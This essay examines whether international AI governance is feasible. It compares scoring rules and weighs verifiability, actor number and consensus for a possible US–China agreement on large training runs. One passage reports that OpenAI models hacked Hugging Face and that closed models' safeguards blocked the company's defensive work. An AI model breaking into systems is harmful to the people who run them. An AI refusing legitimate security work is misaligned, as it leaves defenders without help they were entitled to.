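| 0.5 | 0.10 | No floor | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | No floor | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 5 |

As the target rises, the floors rise and more conditions become necessary. If arms control works similarly, whether verifiability is necessary depends on how much success is wanted. A regime that has to delay a weapon for five years may succeed with checks that would be far too weak for a permanent ban.

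The method allows some exceptions. Four of the 76 cases lie above the stock market ceiling because Vis and Dul draw a trend line through the cases at the edge instead of a boundary around all of them. They also analyzed the data with an older method, qualitative comparative analysis, which checks whether the condition's score is at least as high as the outcome's. Researchers who use it usually call a condition necessary if it reaches 0.90 on a measure of how well the cases fit that pattern. The stock market reached 0.891, narrowly missing that threshold, although it counted as necessary under the first method.

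A required level is also hard to interpret when the score has no natural units. *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, a critique of the method's use in psychology, points out that this is true of most test scores in that field. It is also true of a verifiability reading of 0.65, but not of a count such as seven inspections a year.

Arms control also provides far fewer cases than most statistical studies use. If four out of five regimes had a feature that made no difference to their success, the chance that five successful regimes would all have it would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. An empty cell in such a small table may therefore be luck, and Dul warns that even published studies often claim necessity on unconvincing evidence.

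### Why some gaps cannot be filled

The best case for a necessary condition explains why nothing else could replace it. *Theory*, a chapter of an online guide to Dul's method, lists three questions for anyone making such a claim: why the outcome doesn't occur without the condition, why an existing success would end if the condition disappeared, and why nothing else can make up for its absence.

Verifiability has good answers to all three in one common situation. Two states would each prefer that neither built a weapon than that both did, but the worst result for either is to be the only one without it. If neither can see what the other is doing, a promise to refrain gives little protection, because each knows the other could gain by cheating and would not get caught. Each therefore builds the weapon as a precaution. The same fear would undermine an existing treaty if the states lost the means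 to check it.

Reducing the number of parties from ten to two removes eight possible cheats, but the remaining two still cannot verify each other's compliance. Agreeing that a weapon is dangerous may not solve this problem either, because a state can find the weapon horrifying and be even more afraid of facing it without one of its own.

Harsher penalties cannot deter cheating if detection is impossible. Suppose a state gains G by cheating and incurs a penalty F if caught, which happens with probability p. It has a reason to comply only if p × F is at least G. When p is zero, no penalty is large enough. When p is 0.1, a penalty ten times the gain is enough. The argument therefore supports requiring a minimum probability of detection above zero, but it does not show that the minimum must be high, because a larger penalty can compensate for weaker detection as long as p is above zero.

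The argument also assumes that states are tempted to cheat. A state that would not want the weapon even if its rival had one will comply without being watched, so a treaty among such states needs no inspectors. Consensus strong enough to remove the temptation would therefore make up for a complete lack of verifiability. Verifiability is necessary for every regime only if consensus never gets that strong.

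### Four technologies in one table

Vermeer's RAND report shows how a necessary-condition rule can seem to emerge from history. The table gives Vermeer's readings for all four technologies.

| Technology | Poses risks to safety or security | Has civilian and military uses | Is hard for new developers to enter | Has physical assets that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
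| Genetic engineering, as of 1975 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if the AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that governments can monitor and control. This is a cautious claim that the three conditions are sufficient together, although the "and" makes each look necessary. It does not rule out such a structure for AI that lacks one of them.

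Elsewhere Vermeer comes closer to a claim of necessity, writing that a failure to find comparable physical assets for AI "would limit the applicability" of the nuclear model, though this stops short of ruling the model out. Vermeer is firmer about consensus and considers a moratorium on AI research unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, but this still allows for exceptions.

The list of conditions also varies, so an assessor could find three, four or five depending on the passage. When Vermeer returns to the nuclear scenario later in the report, the list includes dual use and requires physical assets that can be monitored "or" controlled. The word "or" could change a verdict, because if governments could count the chips used for AI but could not stop anyone from buying them, AI would fail the first version of the condition and pass the second. Vermeer adds that something like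 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might help if all parties also agreed on the need to reduce certain risks.

Vermeer does not present the characteristics as a complete set, and notes in a footnote that the ones in the nuclear scenario could also describe automated vehicles. No agency inspects self-driving cars worldwide the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors, so meeting the conditions is evidently not enough to produce a nuclear-style regime.

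Goertz recommends looking at how an author handles individual cases to find out whether they treat the items on a list as necessary. If failing any one item always excludes a case, every item is necessary in practice. Only nuclear technology has a yes for all four of Vermeer's characteristics, and a single case cannot show which of them were necessary for governing it and which were merely present.

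The other technologies are useful evidence if the question is whether any kind of governance can succeed. Vermeer regards the governance of the Internet as mostly successful, although the early Internet posed no overt risk to safety or national security. Biologists widely obeyed the pause on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, even though their field had neither high barriers to entry nor, in Vermeer's table, dual use. The remaining candidate for a necessary condition is controllable physical assets, which all three successes had and encryption lacked. Yet the American government restrained encryption for a time, while academics and industry agreed to it. Controllable assets therefore look typical of successful governance and helpful to it, but Vermeer's cases do not show that they are necessary.

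Vermeer's answers on physical assets are also open to dispute, because the Internet and encryption both consist largely of software and knowledge but depend on physical hardware. Vermeer gives the Internet a yes because governments gained some control through its equipment, and gives encryption a no because its algorithms and software spread regardless. Changing one of these answers would move the total by a quarter of the maximum score if the four conditions were weighted equally, but it could change the verdict by itself if all four were necessary.

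### When the named condition is wrong

An assessor who wrongly calls a condition necessary can reach a confident but false "no". In an additive checklist of eight equally weighted items, one mistaken item can lower the total by at most 0.125. Under the weakest-link rule, the same mistake can lower a technology's score from 0.9 to 0, and high scores on the other conditions cannot raise it. Longer lists provide more opportunities for such a mistake.

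Often the error is to name the condition too narrowly. An assessor may write "on-site inspections" when the regime needs only some way of detecting violations. *Theory* recommends trying to imagine a success without the condition. A claim that a condition is necessary can also be true when an analyst makes it and become false later. On-site inspections, for example, may be necessary only until satellites or other sensors can detect the same violations.

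A false "no" can also be hard to discover. If governments believe that a technology cannot be governed, they may never negotiate the regime that would have proved them wrong. A false "yes" is more likely to be discovered, though a state that complied may learn of the mistake only when its rival reveals the weapon.

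## What the evidence says about AI's verifiability, actor numbers and consensus

To score AI under either rule, an assessor must first rate its verifiability, the number of actors and the degree of consensus, and those ratings depend on the regime being assessed. One possible regime is an agreement between the United States and China, open to other countries, that covers every training run above a set amount of computation. A milder version would require each party to declare such runs in advance and let monitors follow them, as in the case Daley works through. A stricter version would ban all runs above a cap.

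Both forms need a threshold. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large runs and notes that regulatory proposals often call for closer scrutiny of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, or of clusters of chips that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. One with a tenth of the capacity would need almost 12 days. Real clusters are slower, and a higher threshold would give monitors longer, but monitors might still have only days or weeks to notice an undeclared run.

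### What monitors can see

The best reason to score AI high on verifiability is that a very large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, along with a lot of electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Daley points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that once outsiders have located them, an agreement could oblige the operators to hand over records of how they used the chips. A large run can also produce evidence before the developer has a finished model.

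Monitors could check those records against an inventory of chips. If a country has declared a million chips and its data centres' records account for the work of 950,000, monitors would have to find out what the other 50,000 are doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the inventory by tracking chips from the factory to the buyer and requiring sellers to check who their customers are. They would also alter the chips, for example to make them stop at a computation limit or work together only in fixed groups. The hardware changes in particular need more development. The team, which includes a member of the campaign group PauseAI, does not assume that governments are willing to adopt the plan.

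The inventory would have to include chips that China makes for itself. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under US export licences is the second-tier H200. According to Lawder and Chiacu, Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. Nvidia's sales records don't cover Chinese-made chips, so monitors would depend more on access to Chinese factories as China's production grows.

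### What a threshold misses

A developer could split a training run among several companies or countries so that each part stays below the threshold. Daley distinguishes this accounting problem from the detection problem of a secret cluster. Monitors might know about every data centre involved and still not realise they were all training the same model.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because they could let a developer build the kind of model the threshold was meant to prevent without breaking the rules. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take an eighth of that in three years. Satellites and power meters cannot detect this progress, which consists of ideas and code. Models can also improve without a new training run. Daley notes that a reasoning model can gain new capabilities by using more computation to work out its answers.

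A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or more than fourfold a year on average. If that continued, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach today would cover many routine ones within a few years. The team suggests that experts revise the threshold regularly and adjust it when a model reaches a given level of performance on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. But developers might keep such an advance secret, and the parties would still have to agree on the new threshold.

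The agreement would also have little control over copies. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights (unrelated to the weights in a scoring rule). Anyone who obtains the file can copy it without the chips and electricity that training required.

Some researchers are pessimistic about verifying AI agreements in general. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors enforced the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for detecting harmful outcomes in advance, and that methods for studying the inside of a model are not yet good enough to convince experts in general.

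The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI falls in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are deeply integrated and often work in the same way. Checking compliance would therefore mean intruding on both military and economic secrets.

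Both arguments are stronger against a ban on military AI than against a rule on training runs. Inspectors used the neutron detector to answer one narrow question, and they did not need to know what the Soviet Union planned to do with the missile. Similarly, monitors could establish how much computation a training run used without knowing whether the model is dangerous or who will use it. But they would still have to collect information from data centres that do secret work, so Vaynman and Volpe's point about intrusion applies to both kinds of agreement.

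### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that progress on one verification problem can worsen another. Daley starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to check on a rival can also reveal the rival's weaknesses. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them, how much data moves between them and what the training involves. The same information could show a rival how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading company trains its models.

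AI tools that help monitors find a prohibited run can also help spies draw conclusions from data that looks harmless. A series of short compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and data on electricity use. The rival can also keep the data, so the inspected state has to worry about what future tools will extract from it.

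According to Daley, these problems form a loop. A state that fears spying limits what it hands over, which leaves the other side less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying.

Daley draws the point about domestic opponents from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Critics of a complete test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs that might give the test away. Critics could choose the assumptions that most favoured a cheat, while supporters of the ban could emphasise the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over the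 size of undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it.

No AI agreement of this kind exists yet, so the evidence for the loop comes from other weapons and from reasoning about how data centres work. The loop's strength depends largely on how much information monitoring reveals. Cryptographers can already construct zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, chips could use cryptography to confirm how a data centre has used them without disclosing details of the training.

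Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. The work does not show that a whole verification regime could keep secrets from a hostile government. Even a perfect proof would not settle how much remaining doubt the United States or China should accept, or what a rival could learn from its own satellites and spies.

Daley therefore proposes a design standard called filterability, which requires monitoring systems to separate proof of compliance from all other information and to let the inspected party check what they collected, kept and passed on. Daley also wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to start testing methods together before treaty positions become fixed. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and AI changes much faster.

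The loop also creates a problem for scoring. Two governments that trusted each other would allow more access, which would make the same data centres easier to verify. An assessor therefore cannot score verifiability without assuming how much consensus there is, and the British guidance warns about this kind of dependence.

### A plan for inspections

The Uppsala event that produced the verification score also led to a proposal for inspecting AI, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026). The paper examines 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties among many states, international organisations provided the inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. These organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras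 and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

The team proposes a new international organisation with three ways of checking:

- continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer
- on-site inspections, either routine visits to the largest facilities or responses to anomalies and requests from member states
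- automatic challenge inspections when computing activity looks unusual, so that no state has to accuse another

The automatic trigger addresses a weakness in past treaties. According to the team, states have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backed the suspect. A trigger could also save time, which matters if a prohibited run might finish within days.

The treaty data show how negotiators have arranged inspections, but not how often those inspections caught cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also describe several ways AI would be harder to inspect than past weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules for chemical weapons have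 largely held up since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The team does not assess whether the United States and China would accept such a treaty.

### Who has to take part

A high score for actor number means that few parties have to take part. An agreement on training runs could plausibly need as few as two. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that called for talks with China as the only AI superpower besides the United States.

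Counting companies gives a larger number of actors than counting governments. In November, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places in a ranking of generally available models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In Daley's version of the agreement, each government uses national law to bind its own laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters. Another American laboratory would give the US government more to supervise without adding a party to the negotiations.

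This assumes that governments can control their companies. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and may give too little weight to national interests. Vaynman and Volpe propose making companies full participants, alongside leading states, in an "AI cartel". The cartel would set standards that make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, and companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to lucrative markets. Each company that had to consent would then count as an actor.

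Some of the computing power is outside the two superpowers. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions to include overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A training run there might not appear in either superpower's inventory, so the agreement would need the host country's help, or each party would have to be responsible for what its companies do abroad.

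Chip suppliers could make the number of actors smaller or larger. Because few companies can make the most advanced chips, a handful of governments could limit everyone else's access to them. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on these bottlenecks where companies manufacture, distribute and provide access to chips. But the governments that host the factories, such as Taiwan's, then become necessary participants. If China builds a competitive chip industry, controls on foreign suppliers will also have much less effect on China.

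### Models that anyone can download

Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep theirs closed. The less the best downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones, the sooner people almost anywhere can use similar capabilities.

A short lag would not show how many countries could train such a model, since downloading one requires no large training run. If the developer of a downloadable model is in the United States or China, the agreement could cover that developer's future training runs above the threshold, but it could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

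The number of actors therefore depends on what the agreement is supposed to achieve.

| Purpose of the agreement | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Warn the other superpower about serious incidents | The United States and China |
| Declare very large training runs | Both superpowers, plus countries that host their computing power |
| Cap training runs worldwide | All of these, plus any other country where a developer could obtain enough chips |
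| Keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands | Potentially anyone who can run or improve a downloadable model |

Opening the agreement to more countries would also make inspections harder to coordinate. If every member inspected every other, two members would form one pair, ten would form 45 and 29 would form 406. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body avoids this problem and makes findings harder to dismiss as political. Counting only the states that must agree could miss this extra work, but counting every signatory could make a deal that depends mainly on two states look harder than it is.

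### Do experts, companies and publics agree?

Far more people agree that AI is dangerous than agree on what to do about it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council in September that the goal was AI that stays demonstrably under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Few people would object to that goal, but it does not imply a particular limit on training runs.

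Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether slowing AI development would help. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable. A declaration rule could appeal to both, since it would reduce uncertainty without stopping development. A cap would fit Brundage's view much better than Kreps's.

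The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared international rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. His statement is some evidence that a leading company would accept restraint, but choosing to slow down is much easier than letting foreign monitors see how it trains its models.

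Other companies have different interests. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face during the summer, and when Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models for defence, the models' safeguards blocked them. They used a downloadable Chinese model instead. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, so the largest developers may support them partly for commercial reasons.

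Public opinion would affect the agreement mainly through governments. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, so American voters could help or hinder one, while China's leaders face no comparable vote. General worry about AI is weak evidence of support for this agreement, because a voter might want AI companies to be more careful but still object to Chinese monitors learning about American data centres.

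### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have moved closer on AI during 2026, but mostly by agreeing to talk. At their May summit in Beijing, they decided to start a new round of discussions on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives the United States a reason to take part, but Daley expects this kind of exposure to make states cautious.

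In September, during Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up the channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The names differ less than they seem to, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

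In a speech before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could help technical experts develop shared standards. But public statements about the incident channel do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

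After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions is more specific, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these commitments limits a training run or requires anyone to declare one.

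The American position makes a cap look especially unlikely for now. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent called US laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These statements fit Daley's warning that a country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to become lasting and decisive. A declaration rule becomes more attractive if both governments expect the leader's advantage to be temporary.

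Chinese officials speak more favourably about international rules. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should discuss globally applicable rules and standards and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

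This language does not show that China would accept monitors in its data centres. Beijing has an interest in appearing responsible while Washington rejects global controls, and it wants the United States to relax its chip restrictions. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. China might see a limit on training runs as another attempt to hold it back, or it might accept one in exchange for better access to chips. The United States tightened the chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

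| Condition | Case for a high reading | Case for a low reading | What would move the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Very large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Monitors can locate data centres and compare their records with chip inventories. | Split runs, better algorithms and copied models can escape a computation threshold. Closer checks may expose military and commercial secrets. | Higher: joint tests that quickly find undeclared runs and reveal little else. Lower: powerful models that need much smaller runs, or large numbers of uncounted chips. |
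| Actor number (high means few) | The United States and China lead, and each can bind its own companies by law. Few companies make the most advanced chips. | Other countries host computing power, and people almost anywhere can obtain downloadable models. A worldwide cap needs more parties than a declaration rule. | Higher: cooperation from the main host countries and chip suppliers. Lower: new chip makers, or developers elsewhere that can carry out very large runs. |
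| Consensus | Leading scientists and companies want shared rules. Both governments have agreed to talk, report incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions. | Experts disagree about slowing down, and Trump opposes strong regulation. Neither government has committed itself to declaring or limiting training runs. | Higher: a public commitment by both governments to declare large runs, or an agreed definition of minimum guardrails. Lower: an end to the talks, or a belief in either capital that it can gain a lasting lead. |

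## How the two rules reach opposite verdicts on the same readings

Suppose an assessor uses this evidence to score the US–China agreement on large training runs, giving it 0.6 for verifiability, 0.7 for actor number and 0.3 for consensus. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Each is a position on a scale, so 0.6 for verifiability does not mean that monitors have a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation.

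With equal weights, the average reading is:

(0.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.53

AI passes if the pass mark is 0.5, because verifiability and actor number exceed the mark by a total of 0.3 and consensus falls short by only 0.2.

A second assessor accepts all three readings but treats every condition as necessary and requires each to score at least 0.4. Verifiability and actor number meet this threshold, but consensus falls 0.1 short, so AI fails.

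AI passes the additive rule narrowly, with readings that add up to 1.6 against a threshold of 1.5. A drop of more than 0.1 in any one reading would reverse the verdict, and different weights could too. AI fails if consensus gets more than about 43 per cent of the total weight and verifiability and actor number share the rest equally. An assessor can therefore reach a "no" by weighting consensus heavily, without claiming that it is necessary.

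### Two out of three, or all three

The two rules also disagree when the readings are yes or no. If a score of 0.4 or more counts as a yes, AI gets a yes for verifiability and actor number and a no for consensus. It therefore passes if the assessor requires any two of the three conditions, but fails if all three are required.

Examiners face this choice when they combine marks from several tests. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, a single overall score tends to be more reliable than requiring students to pass every test. One likely reason is that one unlucky test can fail a student who must pass them all, but has only a small effect on a total. Teachers in healthcare still often feel strongly that students should pass every test.

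The choice of rule made a large difference in an exam for trainee surgeons. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainees performed simulated operations at eight stations, including a hernia repair and the removal of an appendix. Nine passed on total marks, but only one passed all eight stations. The examiners also tried a milder rule, which required the overall pass mark and a pass in at least half of the stations, and nine trainees again passed.

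### Changing one reading at a time

The table shows how the verdicts on AI change with the readings. The pass mark for the average stays at 0.5, and every condition has a floor of 0.4.

| Case | Verifiability | Actor number | Consensus | Average | Additive verdict | Floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readings | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.53 | Pass | Consensus fails |
| Perfect verifiability | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 | Pass | Consensus fails |
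| Perfect verifiability and actor number | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.77 | Pass | Consensus fails |
| Slightly stronger consensus | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.57 | Pass | All met |
| Weaker verifiability | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.48 | Fail | Consensus fails |
| The same middling reading throughout | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Fail | All met |

Perfect monitoring would raise the average to 0.67 but leave AI below the floor for consensus. A much smaller improvement, from 0.3 to 0.4 on consensus, would raise the average only to 0.57 but would be enough for AI to meet the floor. The floor verdict changes only at the end of that improvement, when moving consensus from 0.39 to 0.40 adds about 0.003 to the average. Because such a small change can reverse the verdict, anyone who relies on a floor has to defend its exact position.

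The last row shows that the additive rule can be the stricter of the two. A technology that scores 0.45 on everything passes the necessary-condition rule because no score is below the floor, but it fails the additive rule because its average is below the pass mark of 0.5. This can happen only because the floor is lower than the pass mark.

Converting the last row to yes-or-no readings turns each 0.45 into a yes, so a technology that failed on its average now scores three out of three.

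The table changes the readings separately, but in practice they may move together. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on its verifiability. Shih and colleagues also expect verification to make more cooperation possible between China and the United States. If every gain of 0.1 in verifiability also raised consensus by 0.05, raising verifiability from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring consensus up to its floor of 0.4 and the average to 0.63.

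Consensus can affect verifiability too. Wan and colleagues expect oversight of advanced AI to rely mainly on reporting duties and checks that begin after a specified trigger, because deep access to AI systems and training data is much harder to arrange and justify. But they think strong political support could lead to closer checks. An assessor who raises one reading and holds the others fixed may therefore underestimate the effect of the change.

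### Which conditions are necessary

The second assessor could keep the same readings and floors and still reach a different verdict by changing the list of necessary conditions. If only verifiability and actor number are necessary, AI scores well above both floors, and its weak consensus counts against it only if the assessor also adds up points.

There are seven ways to choose at least one necessary condition from a list of three. AI fails under the four that include consensus and meets the floors under the other three. With these readings, the result depends only on whether the assessor considers consensus necessary.

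A government can refuse to sign an agreement, but this does not by itself show that governments must agree about a technology's danger, because a government might sign for reasons other than fear of the technology. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. If the threat worked, China would be agreeing partly to protect its trade, and the two governments might still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

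An assessor who calls consensus necessary therefore has to specify what kind. Some willingness to sign an agreement is necessary almost by definition. A shared belief that AI is dangerous is a stronger requirement, and pressure or side payments might substitute for it, at least for a while. A government that joined under pressure would have more reason to leave once the pressure eased, so shared belief may matter more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one.

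### Similar rankings, different verdicts

Two rules can put cases in a similar order and still disagree about which ones pass. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) compared 13 ways of combining measures of well-being. They invented ten countries and scored each from 0 to 1 on carbon emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income, with higher scores meaning better performance.

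Ranking the countries by average score and by lowest score gave fairly similar orders, with a correlation of .75. One country scored zero on both environmental measures but fell only from eighth by average to ninth by lowest score, because it was already near the bottom.

The two rules differ more with a pass mark. If it is 0.5, as in the AI example, seven of the ten countries pass on their average, but only four score at least 0.4 on every measure. The three that pass only on their average reach 0.4 on four measures but not on income. Like AI, each has one weak reading among stronger ones.

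The team also tried a veto, excluding any country that scored below 0.2 on either environmental measure. This removed the country with the two zeros and left the other nine in the comparison.

### Where to put the effort

The two rules also lead to different spending decisions. Under an additive rule, an assessor can divide each condition's weight by the cost of raising its reading by a fixed amount, then invest in the condition with the highest result.

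Suppose, again using invented figures, that raising verifiability by 0.1 costs $100 million and raising consensus by 0.1 costs $300 million. With equal weights, a dollar spent on verifiability adds three times as much to the average as a dollar spent on consensus. A budget of $300 million could raise verifiability from 0.6 to 0.9 and the average to 0.63, or raise consensus to 0.4 and the average to 0.57. The additive assessor would spend the money on monitoring. Consensus would be the better investment only if it had more than three times the weight of verifiability.

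An assessor with a floor of 0.4 on every condition would spend the whole budget on consensus, because AI would still fail with better monitoring. Spending half the budget would raise consensus only to 0.35, which still fails, so the money would be wasted unless someone later paid for the rest. Once consensus reached 0.4, this assessor would have no reason to improve anything further, but the additive assessor would still value a higher total.

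For measuring well-being, da Silva Vieira and colleagues prefer rules that draw attention to bottlenecks, because more money cannot replace a healthy environment. That reasoning applies to an arms control agreement only if its conditions are as hard to substitute for one another.

People who want an AI agreement disagree about whether verification technology is holding it up. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, a podcast interview, calls for urgent work on that technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the technology is not the obstacle. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read their messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Because many companies already keep such logs, it argues, the main thing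 missing is political will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly says its own plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it.

AI Frontiers responds to the worry that inspections would expose secrets by arguing that the inspected companies are already easy to spy on, so inspectors would learn little more than a determined government could steal. But a government may tolerate a risk of theft and still refuse to admit inspectors.

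Someone's advice alone is not enough to tell which rule they are using. The Center for Humane Technology wants verification technology because it would make trust possible. A person could agree and still believe consensus is the missing necessary condition, because better monitoring might be the best way to produce consensus.

### Locating a disagreement

Two people who disagree about whether AI can be governed may be using different scoring rules, but they may also have different readings or different regimes in mind. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a test for whether a dispute is only about words, in which the two people stop using the disputed word and look for something they still disagree about.

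Chalmers takes an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

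Avoiding the word "governable" helps here because each person then has to name a regime and predict what would happen to it, for example that Washington and Beijing would agree to a cap on training runs and keep it for ten years. This ends some disputes because the two people were talking about different regimes. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) opens with a supporter proposing a pause that both America and China would have to observe. The opponent objects to America pausing alone. Someone could consistently support the proposal and share the objection.

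The same person can also reach different verdicts on different regimes. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, argues that a pause would collapse as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating. He is more hopeful about crisis hotlines and about requiring human approval for lethal force, because each country would benefit from these whatever its rival did. For Amir, then, verifiability is necessary for a pause but not for every AI regime. His argument is stronger for hotlines than for human approval, since a military might gain an advantage by letting its weapons react faster than a human can approve.

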